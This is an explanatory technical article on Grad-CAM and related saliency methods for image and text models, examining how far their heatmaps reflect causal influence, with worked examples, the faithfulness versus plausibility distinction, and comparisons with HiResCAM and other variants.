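# Grad-CAM and related saliency methods: how far they track causal influence in image and text models

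## What a saliency map is and what causal influence means

A saliency map scores each part of an input by how much it matters to one output of a neural network. Many papers call this an attribution or a heatmap. In a photograph, the parts are pixels or larger regions, and software usually draws the map as a coloured overlay. In a text, the parts are words or pieces of words. People use saliency maps to check what a network relies on, such as whether a program that detects pneumonia in X-rays responds to the lungs or to something else in the frame. The best-known method for images is Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping), which adds up grids of values from inside the network, using averaged gradients as weights.

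That definition depends on what "matters" means. The literature uses the word for several quantities, which can give different results even for a sum of two terms.

### The networks and their parts

An image classifier is a network that takes in a picture as a grid of numbers and returns a class score, or logit, for each class it has learned, such as "train" or "boat". A final step converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Saliency methods mostly work on the score because each probability depends on the scores of all the classes, so "train" can become more probable merely because the score for "boat" fell.

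Most of the classifiers in this literature are convolutional networks. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image and computes a weighted sum at every position. These sums form a new grid, the feature map, with high values where the image resembles the filter's pattern, such as a vertical edge. A layer has many filters, or channels, so it produces many feature maps, and the next layer runs its own filters over them. Deeper layers have coarser grids and respond to larger patterns, but they roughly keep the image's layout, so a map computed deep inside the network can be stretched back over the image.

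The gradient is the list of rates at which the class score changes when each input number is changed slightly and the rest are held fixed. One backward pass through the network computes the rate for every pixel, whereas altering pixels to see the effect requires a separate run for each alteration. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, mention that this second approach can take up to hours for a single image. Much of the appeal of gradient methods is their speed.

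Language models take in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The network converts each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers learned in training. A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes information from other positions in the text into each position. The model then outputs a score for every token that could come next, or for each class if it sorts texts into categories. A word can't be changed by a small amount, so the gradient is computed with respect to the numbers in the embedding, and a further step is needed to turn the result into a score for the whole word.

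### Sensitivity, contribution and causal effect

People read saliency maps as showing sensitivity, contribution or causal effect. Sensitivity is the gradient, and contribution is the gradient times the input value. The causal effect of a part of the input is the change in the output from replacing that part and keeping everything else the same, measured here as the original output minus the new one.

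Take the function f = 3a + 0.5b at a = 0 and b = 4, where the output is 2.

| Quantity | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (gradient) | 3 | 0.5 |
| Contribution (gradient times input) | 0 | 2 |
| Causal effect, replacing each input by 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Causal effect, replacing each input by 1 | −3 | 1.5 |

The output is six times as sensitive to a as to b, but b contributes all of the output and a contributes none. Replacing each input with 0 gives the same result as the contribution. Replacing each with 1 ranks a first again, with a minus sign, because the output would be 3 higher if a were 1. Every row is correct. In a linear function, the effect of a replacement is always the weight times the difference between the actual value and the replacement value, and gradient times input is the case where the replacement value is zero.

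Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference between a gradient and a contribution with an investment example. A model predicts capital in ten years as 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another, and the investor has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second. The gradient is nearly ten times larger for the second investment, so the next dollar should go there. But the first investment contributes $105,000 of the predicted $115,000, and the second only $10,000. Both measures are useful, but readers can go wrong by mistaking one for the other. Inconsistent terminology makes this easier. Ancona and colleagues call the gradient "local" and the contribution "global", while Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, use the two words the other way round.

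An input has no single causal effect on an output, because the effect depends on what value replaces the input. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) starts from this point. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists common replacements, including all zeros, the population average, samples from the training data, a blurred copy of the image and a paraphrase of the sentence. Each choice involves assumptions. If zero stands for black, gradient times input gives every black pixel a contribution of exactly zero, even if the blackness is what makes the animal a black cat. Replacing pixels with grey or a blur avoids this problem but involves other assumptions, and it may produce an image unlike any in the training data.

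In a linear function, one can convert between the quantities by hand, but real networks are nonlinear. The gradient is a straight-line approximation that holds for very small changes around the input (*Trustworthy Machine Learning*, 2023), and removing an object from a photograph is not a small change. Suppose an output rises with x until x reaches 1 and then stays flat. At x = 3 the gradient is zero, and so is gradient times input, yet replacing x by 0 takes the output from 1 to 0. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) separates three possible meanings of a zero score. The output may have zero slope in x at this exact point, or not depend on x anywhere in a neighbourhood, or not depend on x at all. The third condition implies the first two, but neither of them implies the third. A dark patch on a gradient map therefore guarantees very little about how the output would change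 if one painted over that patch.

Inputs can also be redundant. Suppose the output is the larger of a and b, and both are 1. Replacing one of them with 0 leaves the output at 1, but replacing both reduces it to 0. One score per input can't match all of these effects, because the scores would each have to be 0 to match the single replacements but add up to 1 to match the joint one. More generally, Ancona and colleagues proved for the five methods they compared that a group's scores add up to the effect of removing that group, for every possible group of inputs, only when the model behaves linearly. The same redundancy occurs in a photograph with two wheels if either is enough for the model to output "bicycle". Someone who covers one wheel at a time could wrongly conclude that wheels are irrelevant.

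### Causes in the model and causes in the world

Suppose a classifier detects pneumonia from metal markers in chest X-rays, a case that Draelos and Carin cite. Erasing the marker from the image changes the class score, so the marker has a causal effect on the model's output, though not on the patient's lungs. A saliency map can at best show what the output depends on. It adds no evidence to what was already in the training data about whether the highlighted feature causes anything outside the model.

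Sources disagree about whether to use the word "causal" here. Janzing and colleagues treat an algorithm's inputs as causes of its output. They stress that this applies only to the technical system, whose inputs can be set at will, whatever their relations in the real world. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, call the same operation, changing one feature while holding the others constant, "inherently" a matter of association. In their example, a model predicts drownings from ice cream sales. Raising the sales figure raises the prediction, even though ice cream sales don't cause drownings. Sarpong and Commey also class all gradient methods as associational unless strong assumptions hold about how the data arose.

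Most of this dispute arises because the two sides have different systems in mind. Setting an input and rerunning the program is an experiment on the program, not on swimmers. Cheng and colleagues worked out when a feature's effect on the program's prediction also reveals a cause of the real outcome. In the simplest case, the data must contain every relevant variable and no consequences of the outcome, the statistical dependences in the data must match the true causal structure, and the model must have learned the conditional probabilities exactly. Then a feature has a nonzero average effect on the prediction if and only if it is a direct cause of the outcome. Few people who draw a heatmap over a photograph could confirm that all these conditions hold.

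Correlations in the data can distort even a claim about the model alone. Janzing and colleagues give the example of a function that returns its first input and ignores its second, on data where the two inputs are always equal and are 0 or 1 equally often. Some methods treat an input as absent by averaging over the values it tends to take given the remaining inputs. These methods give the second input a score of 0.25 when both inputs are 1, because it carries information about the first, even though changing it never changes the output. Drawing the missing value independently of the remaining inputs gives a score of zero, which is correct if the question is what the function depends on.

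### Faithfulness and plausibility

A saliency map can match what the model's output depends on, what a person expects to matter, or both. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning process, from plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. For images, *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) requires a faithful map to identify all regions that substantially influence the output, and no others.

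An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the predictions with sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its output. So a study in which users perform better with the maps does not test faithfulness. The worst case they describe is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and believes that the explanation reflects how the model reached that prediction.

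They go further and rule out human judgement in faithfulness tests altogether, because people who understood the model well enough to mark the correct explanation would not need one. Human labels are also unsuitable because they encode what the model should have done, while a method should explain the model's mistakes as well as its successes. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) describes how researchers working on text often score highlights by their resemblance to highlights that people made. This is a reasonable way to measure plausibility, but it does not measure faithfulness.

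Perfect faithfulness is probably impossible. An explanation compresses the model, so it loses information and will be wrong on some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg call a strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" and propose judging faithfulness by degree, for a given model and range of inputs. Measuring that degree is still not routine. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, with conclusions that vary across tasks and models.

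### Why overlap with the object is the wrong test

For images, human labels are usually outlines. Someone traces an object, such as a train, and the researcher computes intersection over union, which is the area shared by the highlighted region and the object, divided by the total area they cover. A simpler test, the pointing game, checks whether the highest-scoring pixel falls inside the outline.

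Draelos and Carin argue that neither kind of score measures whether a map is correct. If a model has used the tracks to identify a train, a correct map highlights the tracks and scores poorly because it overlaps little with the train, while an incorrect map that covers the train scores well. The test assumes that the model uses the train itself, which is what people make the map to find out. Better outlines would not fix the test, because it needs an outline of the region the model used, and no annotator knows where that is.

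Some image classifiers rely on parts of the picture outside the object they identify. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reports one that recognised trains by rails and boats by water. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined a classifier with excellent test accuracy whose heatmaps for "horse" centred on a lower corner of the picture. About a fifth of the horse photographs in the dataset had a source tag there. When the researchers cut the tag out, the classifier's "horse" output weakened significantly, while the output of a second network, whose heatmap lay on horse and rider, barely changed. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the first classifier's answer switched from "car" to "horse". Its heatmap would have scored poorly on overlap with the horse, even though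 it led the researchers to the fault.

Some recent papers still measure faithfulness by agreement with human annotations. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) lists the pointing game and intersection over union among measures of fidelity, and *SL-CBM* (2026) scores "locality faithfulness" partly by overlap with hand-drawn masks.

*Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues, 2026) describes a brain-scan experiment in which Grad-CAM maps overlapped more with tumours but did not clearly become more faithful to the classifier. The team trained a classifier for three tumour types with an extra objective that rewards maps for staying consistent when the image is flipped or cropped. The share of maps whose peak lay inside the tumour rose from 27.24% without this objective to 36.02% with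 it. To test faithfulness, the team removed or restored pixels in the order the maps ranked them and recorded the classifier's output. One test improved (0.73 to 0.78), one got worse (0.36 to 0.41, where lower is better) and a third stayed at 0.57. These results don't prove that faithfulness was unchanged, because the experiment used one dataset and one random seed, and the differences were about the size of the spread between data splits. For pituitary tumours, both classifiers were right more than 94% of the time, but the peak of the map fell inside the tumour in under 13% of cases. Earlier work had found that information outside the tumour can predict the tumour type in this dataset. The maps may therefore be wrong, or they may correctly reflect a classifier that ignores the tumour, and measuring overlap cannot distinguish between these explanations.

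Draelos and Carin argue that overlap between the map and the object has one legitimate use. If a method is already known to be faithful for a certain network, poor overlap shows that the network relies on background or on objects that tend to appear alongside the target. They add that a mathematical proof is the only way to know that a method is faithful. That seems too strict, because Lapuschkin and colleagues tested the corner of the horse photographs without a proof, by cutting out the tag and measuring the effect on the output.

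## How to compute a Grad-CAM map

Grad-CAM extends CAM (class activation mapping). *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) introduced CAM for one type of network, in which the map is an exact breakdown of the class score.

### CAM

CAM needs a network that ends in a particular way. After the last convolutional layer, the network averages each feature map over all its positions, which leaves one number per channel. This step is global average pooling. A single layer then multiplies the averages by learned weights, with a separate set of weights for each class, and adds up the products to get the class scores. The order of averaging and weighting makes no difference to the result, so one can apply the class weights to the feature maps first and get a grid instead of a single number:

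CAM(i, j) = Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(i, j)

Here Aₖ(i, j) is the value of feature map k at row i and column j, and wₖ is the weight of channel k for the chosen class. The average of this grid equals the class score if the last layer adds no constant. Zhou and colleagues set that constant to zero and report that this has little or no effect on accuracy.

Many networks of the time, including the widely used image classifiers AlexNet and VGG, instead passed their feature maps through several fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input. Zhou and colleagues removed those layers, added pooling and a single final layer, and retrained the networks on 1.3 million images. In most cases classification accuracy fell by 1 to 2 percentage points. The resulting maps describe the rebuilt networks, so they are little help in explaining the originals.

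### The steps of Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, avoided the rebuilding by computing the weights from gradients. The steps are:

1. Choose the output to explain, usually the score y of one class.
2. Run the image through the network and store the feature maps Aₖ of one convolutional layer, usually the last.
3. Compute the gradient of y with respect to every value in those feature maps.
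4. Average the gradients over the Z positions of each feature map. The result is the channel weight: αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j).
5. Multiply each feature map by its channel weight and add up the products.
6. Apply ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero: map = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ Aₖ).
7. Enlarge the map to the size of the image and rescale its values to run from 0 to 1.

The procedure takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass. The output in step 1 can be any number that the network computes in differentiable steps. For example, Selvaraju and colleagues asked a visual question-answering network what colour a fire hydrant was. The map for the answer "red" highlighted the hydrant's red lower part, and the map for "yellow" highlighted its yellow cap.

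With a classifier, the user has to choose which class to explain. The predicted class is the right choice for finding out why the network gave its answer, even a wrong one. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (Cai, 2025) includes an image of a tiger shark that a network classified as a hammerhead. The map for "hammerhead" highlighted only the tail, which suggests that the confusion arose there. A map for "tiger shark" would instead have shown which regions supported the correct class.

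### A worked example

Take a network with a pooling head, two feature maps of two by two values, and class weights of 2 and −1.

| Position | Feature map 1 | Feature map 2 | Weighted sum | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Top right | 0 | 2 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 2 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 8 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

The feature maps average 2 and 1, so the class score is 2 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 3. Raising any single value in the first map by 1 raises its average by a quarter and the score by 0.5. The gradient is therefore 0.5 at all four positions, so the channel weight is also 0.5. By the same reasoning, the second channel weight is −0.25. The weighted sum at the top left is 0.5 × 4 − 0.25 × 0 = 2.

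CAM would use the class weights 2 and −1 directly and give 8 and −2 where Grad-CAM gives 2 and −0.5. The values differ by a factor of four, the number of positions, which rescaling removes. Selvaraju and colleagues prove that, apart from the ReLU, the two methods agree up to a constant factor for every network with such a head.

Before ReLU, the four values add up to the class score. Each value is also the causal effect of setting that position to zero in both feature maps. Without the top-left values the score drops from 3 to 1, and without the top-right values it rises to 3.5. This works because everything after the feature maps is linear and the gradient is the same at every position, so that, as Cai also notes, averaging loses nothing. When nonlinear layers follow the chosen layer, the gradient can differ between positions, and averaging discards the differences. (A variant called HiResCAM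 omits the averaging.)

Even in the exact case, a Grad-CAM map gives the effect of changing a cell in a feature map, not a patch of the image. That cell can depend on a much larger part of the image than the square it covers once the map is enlarged.

### Class score or probability

The original Grad-CAM uses the class score, but some implementations use the probability instead (Lerma and Lucas, 2023, *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*). The resulting maps can highlight different regions. Suppose the network in the example has one other class, with weights 2 and 0. This second class has a score of 4, and its map has 2 at the top left and bottom right and 0 elsewhere. Setting the top-left values to zero now lowers both class scores by 2 and leaves the probabilities unchanged. Yet Grad-CAM highlights only the top left and bottom right for the first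 class.

Lerma and Lucas point out that two networks can give identical probabilities but have very different score gradients. This can happen when all of one network's class scores differ from the other's by the same amount, and that amount varies with the input. Training does not determine which of the two networks results, because it compares only the probabilities with the labels.

Cai worked out how the two kinds of map are related. Before ReLU, the probability map for class c is

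p(c) × Σₖ p(k) × (map of c − map of k)

where p is a probability, k runs over all the other classes, and the maps on the right come from class scores. Subtracting the other maps removes evidence that the classes share. In a picture of a boxer dog and a tiger cat, the score map for "tiger cat" from a network called ResNet-18 also highlighted the dog, but the probability map did not. The formula also has a weakness. When p(c) is close to 1, every other probability is close to 0 and the map fades away. ResNet-18 gave an axolotl a probability above 1 − 10⁻¹⁵, and the probability map failed to highlight the animal, while the score map found it.

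Using the logarithm of the probability does not help much. Its gradient is the gradient of the probability divided by p(c), and p(c) is the same at every position, so the map is identical after rescaling. Cai proposes computing the map from the sum of the class score and the log probability instead.

Researchers disagree on whether class scores or probabilities are the better default. Lerma and Lucas prefer probabilities in general but suggest class scores for Grad-CAM, because the gradient of a probability fades when the network is confident. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports that CAM-type methods tended to perform better on probabilities. The choice should probably depend on the question. The class score is suitable for finding what raises the "cat" score, even if it also raises other scores. To find why the network answered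 "cat" rather than "dog", one can take the gradient of the difference between the two class scores, which removes the evidence they share and doesn't fade when the network is confident.

### Which layer

Selvaraju and colleagues recommend the last convolutional layer because, they argue, deep layers respond to meaningful things such as parts of objects, while the fully connected layers after them lose the layout of the image. The resulting map is coarse. In VGG-16, this layer has a 14 by 14 grid, so on an image 224 pixels wide each value corresponds to a square of 16 by 16 pixels. The map is enlarged by interpolation, so the smooth outlines in the final picture contain no extra information. When the researchers used the maps as a starting point for tracing objects, the tracings missed thin bicycles, possibly because the maps were so coarse.

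The earlier the layer, the less accurately its map located the object. In a 200-layer network, the maps got much worse at the points where the network shrinks its grid. But the researchers judged layers largely by which maps looked best, which tests plausibility. Earlier layers can also be expected to give less faithful maps, because the further a layer is from the output, the more nonlinear computation a single weight per channel has to summarise.

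### Negative values and the "counterfactual" map

Selvaraju and colleagues apply ReLU because they want only the features that raise the class score, and because negative areas often belong to other objects in the picture. To test this choice, they drew a box around the highlighted area and measured top-1 localisation error, the share of images for which either the network's top predicted class or the box is wrong. The error was 59.65% with ReLU and 74.98% without it.

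In the same series of tests, replacing every gradient with its absolute value lowered the error to 58.19%, even though the map then treats channels that reduce the class score as if they increased it. In the worked example, the top right would get +0.5 instead of −0.5. This is a reason to distrust the measure, since a change that gets the direction of an effect wrong can evidently still improve the boxes.

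ReLU removes information about what the output depends on, so Cai regards the map before ReLU as the original explanation. If ReLU is used, it belongs after the sum over channels. Some variants, such as LayerCAM, apply it to the gradients before summing, so a position where one channel adds 3 and another subtracts 3 gets a score of 3, even though the two cancel out.

Selvaraju and colleagues also propose a map of the opposing evidence, made by reversing the sign of the gradients and carrying out the remaining steps as before. In the example, the channel weights become −0.5 and 0.25, and after ReLU the map shows 0.5 at the top right and bottom left and 0 elsewhere. The ordinary map drops the values in those two places. The researchers call this a counterfactual explanation, because removing what is in those regions should make the network more confident in the class. Computing the map doesn't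 remove anything, so this is a prediction that one could test by editing the image. The arithmetic guarantees the result for the feature maps only in special cases such as the pooling head.

### Rescaling hides magnitude

The last step usually subtracts the map's lowest value and divides by the difference between the highest and the lowest. In the example, this turns 2 and 0 into 1 and 0. If all the values in the feature maps were a hundred times smaller, the class score would be 0.03 instead of 3, but the heatmap would look the same. Red areas on two images can therefore stand for very different amounts of evidence. The same is true of maps for two classes in one image, or of an ordinary map and its sign-reversed counterpart. In the example, the strongest supporting value is 2 and the strongest opposing value is 0.5, but each becomes 1 when rescaled separately. To compare maps, one should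 put them on a common scale, or at least report the highest value each map had before rescaling.

Rescaling distorts a map more without the ReLU. For example, subtracting the lowest value and dividing by the range turns the values 2, 2, 0 and −8 into 1, 1, 0.8 and 0, so a position that contributes nothing appears almost as bright as the strongest ones. *Normalization Matters in Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2021) found that such very low values occur in quite a lot of images and make any fixed cut-off between object and background unreliable. Ignoring negative values and dividing by the maximum avoided the problem. A map that keeps its negative values is better drawn with a colour scale centred on zero.

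### Vision transformers

A vision transformer has no convolutional feature maps. It cuts the image into square patches, turns each patch into a token and passes the tokens through layers of attention. Many of these models add one extra token that belongs to no patch and compute the class scores from that token alone. To apply Grad-CAM to such a model, people usually drop the extra token, arrange the others in a grid that matches the positions of their patches, and treat each entry in a token's list of numbers as a channel.

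Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe the remaining choices in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*. One can use any layer and any of several quantities inside it, and take the channel weights from the gradients at either the patch tokens or the extra token. They count well over 100 plausible maps for a single standard model. For a photograph of a terrier that the model classified correctly, some maps highlighted the dog, others highlighted the surroundings, and some looked almost inverted.

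Some maps from the last layer were nearly blank. By that stage only the class token still feeds into the class scores, so changing the patch tokens has no effect and their gradients are zero. The blank map correctly shows that those tokens no longer matter, but it doesn't show which parts of the image the model used. A bright square can also mislead, because attention mixes information between positions in every layer. A late token may hold information from distant patches, so the evidence may not have come from the square that is highlighted.

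Wall and colleagues examined 175 papers that apply Grad-CAM or a related method to vision transformers. Only 26 justified their adaptation or cited earlier work as its basis, and 101 cited only methods designed for convolutional networks. "We used Grad-CAM" therefore doesn't fully describe how a transformer heatmap was made. Readers also need to know which layer, which quantity within it and which output were used, where the channel weights came from, and how the extra token was handled. Without these details, they can't tell whether the researchers chose the method in advance or picked the best-looking map.

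*Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) notes that the CAM formula works unchanged for transformers that average their patch tokens and pass the result to a single linear layer.

### Guided Grad-CAM

A Grad-CAM map can show that the cat region matters for "tiger cat" but not whether the stripes do. To add detail, Selvaraju and colleagues combined it with guided backpropagation, which computes a gradient for every pixel but passes gradients back only where both the gradient and the network's activation are positive. They enlarged the Grad-CAM map and multiplied the two maps pixel by pixel. The resulting map, called Guided Grad-CAM, shows the cat's stripes and pointed ears in sharp outline for "tiger cat".

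The fine detail in a Guided Grad-CAM picture is weaker evidence of causal influence than it looks. The researchers observe that guided backpropagation gives nearly identical pictures for different classes, so the cat's stripes also appear in its picture for "boxer". Only the coarse Grad-CAM map is specific to the class, and it darkens everything outside the cat. Guided Grad-CAM would therefore show the stripes clearly whether or not they made the network answer "tiger cat" rather than the name of some other cat.

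### What the original evaluation measured

In the main localisation test of the 2016 Grad-CAM paper, the researchers kept the parts of each map above 15% of its maximum and drew a box around the largest connected area. On VGG-16, top-1 localisation error was 56.51% for Grad-CAM and 61.12% for plain gradients. The plain-gradient figure also appears in Zhou and colleagues' earlier results. CAM had an error of 57.20% on a rebuilt network that classified less accurately.

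These errors include images that the network misclassified, which were about 30% of all images for the unmodified VGG-16. Among the images it classified correctly, the Grad-CAM box was right for roughly 62% and the plain-gradient box for 56%. The test shows that Grad-CAM finds objects fairly well without training on boxes but, like any measure of overlap, doesn't show that the network used those objects.

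In another test, 43 online workers looked at maps for photographs that contained two kinds of object and said which of the two each map depicted. They were right 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% with guided backpropagation alone, while guessing would give 50%. Guided Grad-CAM maps for different classes therefore differ in ways that people can sometimes recognise. A map must vary with the class to explain one class rather than another, but a map that does so can still highlight the wrong evidence.

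A second group of 54 workers compared maps from VGG-16 and the less accurate AlexNet, for images that both had classified correctly, and rated which network seemed more reliable. On a scale from −2 to 2, where positive numbers favour VGG-16, the average was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation, so workers tended to prefer the better network with either method. Jacovi and Goldberg's argument about user studies implies that maps can help people choose the right network without reflecting how it works. The researchers tested faithfulness separately, by comparing the maps with the effect of covering patches of the image.

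Selvaraju and colleagues also tested Grad-CAM on an adversarial image, a picture with changes that are too small to see but make a network misclassify it. The picture showed a boxer dog and a tiger cat, but VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and "tiger cat" only 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁷. The Grad-CAM map for "tiger cat" still highlighted the cat, and the map for "boxer" still highlighted the dog. The researchers took this as a sign that Grad-CAM is robust.

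The "tiger cat" map is less useful for explaining the network's answer, which was "airliner". The probabilities imply that the class score for "airliner" was about 37 points higher than the score for "tiger cat", but the map does not show this gap. The map is computed from one class score and then rescaled, so it looks much the same whether that class has the highest score or one far below it. It may still correctly show which region contributed most to the "tiger cat" score. Explaining the "airliner" answer would require a map for "airliner" or for the difference between the two scores.

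## When Grad-CAM highlights regions the network did not use

A Grad-CAM map can be bright over a region that had no effect on the output. One cause is the channel weight, which applies to a whole feature map even when the later layers use only part of it. Another is that each value in the Grad-CAM map depends on a much wider area of the image than the square it covers.

### What averaging the gradient hides

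Averaging the gradients loses nothing with a pooling head. Suppose the two feature maps from the worked example instead feed into a fully connected layer, which has a separate weight for every position in every map. For the first map, the weights are 1 in the top row and 0 in the bottom row. For the second, they are −0.5 in the top row and 0 in the bottom row.

| Position | Map 1 value × weight | Map 2 value × weight | Grad-CAM after ReLU | Causal effect of setting the position to zero |
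|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 × 1 | 0 × −0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| Top right | 0 × 1 | 2 × −0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| Bottom left | 0 × 0 | 2 × 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 4 × 0 | 0 × 0 | 2 | 0 |

The class score is still 4 − 1 = 3. The gradients are now the weights themselves, and their averages are still 0.5 and −0.25, so Grad-CAM gives the same map as it did for the pooling head. But the map is as bright at the bottom right as at the top left, even though the bottom row no longer affects the score.

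No other choice of channel weights would fix this. Both corners have a 4 in the first feature map and a 0 in the second, so any method that multiplies each feature map by a single number gives them equal scores. Checking that the map adds up to the class score would not reveal the problem either, because the Grad-CAM values before ReLU are 2, −0.5, −0.5 and 2, which add up to 3.

Averaging the gradients can also hide evidence the network uses. If a channel has weights of 1 in the top row and −1 in the bottom row, their average is zero and the channel drops out of the map, even though the network subtracts one row from the other. More generally, Draelos and Carin describe how each weighted feature map keeps the relative sizes of its values and either keeps or flips all their signs, whatever the gradient is at each position.

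### HiResCAM

Draelos and Carin's alternative, HiResCAM, leaves out the averaging. It multiplies each value in the feature maps by its own gradient and then adds up the channels:

HiResCAM(i, j) = Σₖ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j) × Aₖ(i, j)

This is gradient times input, applied to the feature maps instead of the pixels. In the example, it gives 4 and −1 in the top row and 0 and 0 in the bottom row, which match the causal effects in the last column of the table.

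The match is exact for any network with a single fully connected layer after its last convolutional layer. The class score of such a network is

y = b + Σₖ Σᵢⱼ wₖ(i, j) Aₖ(i, j)

where b is a constant. The gradient with respect to Aₖ(i, j) is wₖ(i, j), so the HiResCAM value at a position is Σₖ wₖ(i, j) Aₖ(i, j). That is the part of the class score that comes from that position. The values add up to y − b, and setting a position to zero in every channel lowers the score by exactly its value. A HiResCAM value of zero can still hide two channels that cancel each other out, and a replacement value other than zero would give different effects.

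A pooling head is a special case in which wₖ(i, j) equals wₖ/Z at all Z positions. Within each channel, every gradient then equals the average gradient, so HiResCAM gives the same map as Grad-CAM and, after rescaling, as CAM. Draelos and Carin list ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets among the networks with this kind of head. Switching from Grad-CAM to HiResCAM at the last convolutional layer of a standard ResNet therefore does not change the map.

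The proof does not cover earlier layers of a ResNet, or any layer of AlexNet or VGG, which end in several fully connected layers. The rest of the network after these layers is nonlinear, and HiResCAM can also be wrong there. For example, two units can compute y = ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(1 − x). At x = 2 the output and gradient are both 1, so HiResCAM gives x a score of 2, but setting x to 0 leaves the output at 1. A weaker guarantee holds for every network. If the later layers do not use a position at all, its gradient is zero and so is its HiResCAM value. Draelos and Carin knew of no gradient-based method with a full guarantee for every architecture and layer. For sensitive uses, they recommend CAM on a network with a pooling head, or HiResCAM on one that ends in a single fully connected layer.

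To compare the two methods where they differ, Draelos and Carin rebuilt a ResNet and a DenseNet to end in one fully connected layer without pooling, and trained them on photographs of 20 kinds of object. They report that HiResCAM's distance from the locations the model used was zero for every class, while Grad-CAM's was always above zero. HiResCAM's distance had to be zero, because its map defines those locations for such networks. Grad-CAM's distances, however, show that averaging the gradients changed the maps in practice.

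They also asked 42 online workers to compare Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps from the ResNet. For most classes, the workers more often judged the Grad-CAM map to be bigger, smoother and more focused on the object. For dogs, 71% of answers called the Grad-CAM map bigger and 14% the HiResCAM map, but for potted plants the figures were 22% and 68%. Grad-CAM also had the higher intersection over union, 31.8% to 29.1%, even though it misrepresents what these networks used. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-Off of Gradient-Based Explanations* describes a general version of this trade-off, in which Grad-CAM produces smoother but less faithful maps by explaining a simplified substitute for the network.

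The error can also make a network look worse than it is. Draelos and Carin show chest scans in which a network detected a lung abnormality. HiResCAM highlighted the lungs, but Grad-CAM highlighted the heart or the body wall. A doctor who saw only the Grad-CAM map might reject the network because it seemed to rely on the wrong part of the body.

### A network that cannot use the bottom of the image

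Saliency maps are hard to check because there are no known correct maps to compare them with, as Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*. One way around this is to build a network that cannot use part of the image, so the correct score for that part is known to be zero. In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) do this by arranging several pictures in a grid and giving each its own classification head, which the other pictures cannot influence.

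*CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, 2024) studies networks that cannot use the bottom of an image. It starts with a theorem about a small untrained network with one convolutional layer, a pooling step and one linear layer. The weights are random, except that the linear layer's weights for the lower half of the feature maps are zero. If the network has more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM score is positive wherever the underlying image patch is not completely black, even in the lower half. The guaranteed minimum for this expected score grows with the number of filters and the brightness of the patch.

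The theorem is weaker evidence than it may sound. With random weights, the sum over channels is negative as often as positive, and ReLU turns the negative sums into zeros, so the expected value is almost bound to be positive. The theorem does show that weights from the upper half affect the scores in the lower half. The researchers used a version of VGG-16 to test whether this still happens after training.

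The researchers permanently set to zero the weights connecting the bottom nine of the 14 rows in the last convolutional layer's feature maps to the next layer. Some pixels covered by those rows can still affect the output through the rows above, but the lowest 54 of the image's 224 pixel rows, or 24% of its area, cannot. The network still learned to classify, ranking the correct class among its top five for 87.0% of images, compared with 90.4% for the same network without the cut.

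The researchers used two sets of 100 test images, each image with one animal in the usable part and another of the same kind in the unusable part. They made one set by splicing two photographs together and the other by having an image generator draw one animal on top of another. They then divided the magnitude (the square root of the sum of squared values) of the map in the unusable part by the magnitude of the whole map. For Grad-CAM, the result averaged 22.7% on the spliced images and 21.6% on the generated ones. EigenCAM, which takes the main pattern in the feature maps and ignores the class score, averaged 51.7% and 55.8%. HiResCAM averaged 0% on both.

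Each percentage is the square root of a share of the map's summed squares, not a share of the highlighted area. A map with the same value everywhere would score 49%, the square root of 0.24, so EigenCAM did no better than that. Grad-CAM did considerably better, and its score of 22.7% corresponds to about 5% of the summed squares. In the examples, however, Grad-CAM still visibly colours parts of an animal that had no influence on the output.

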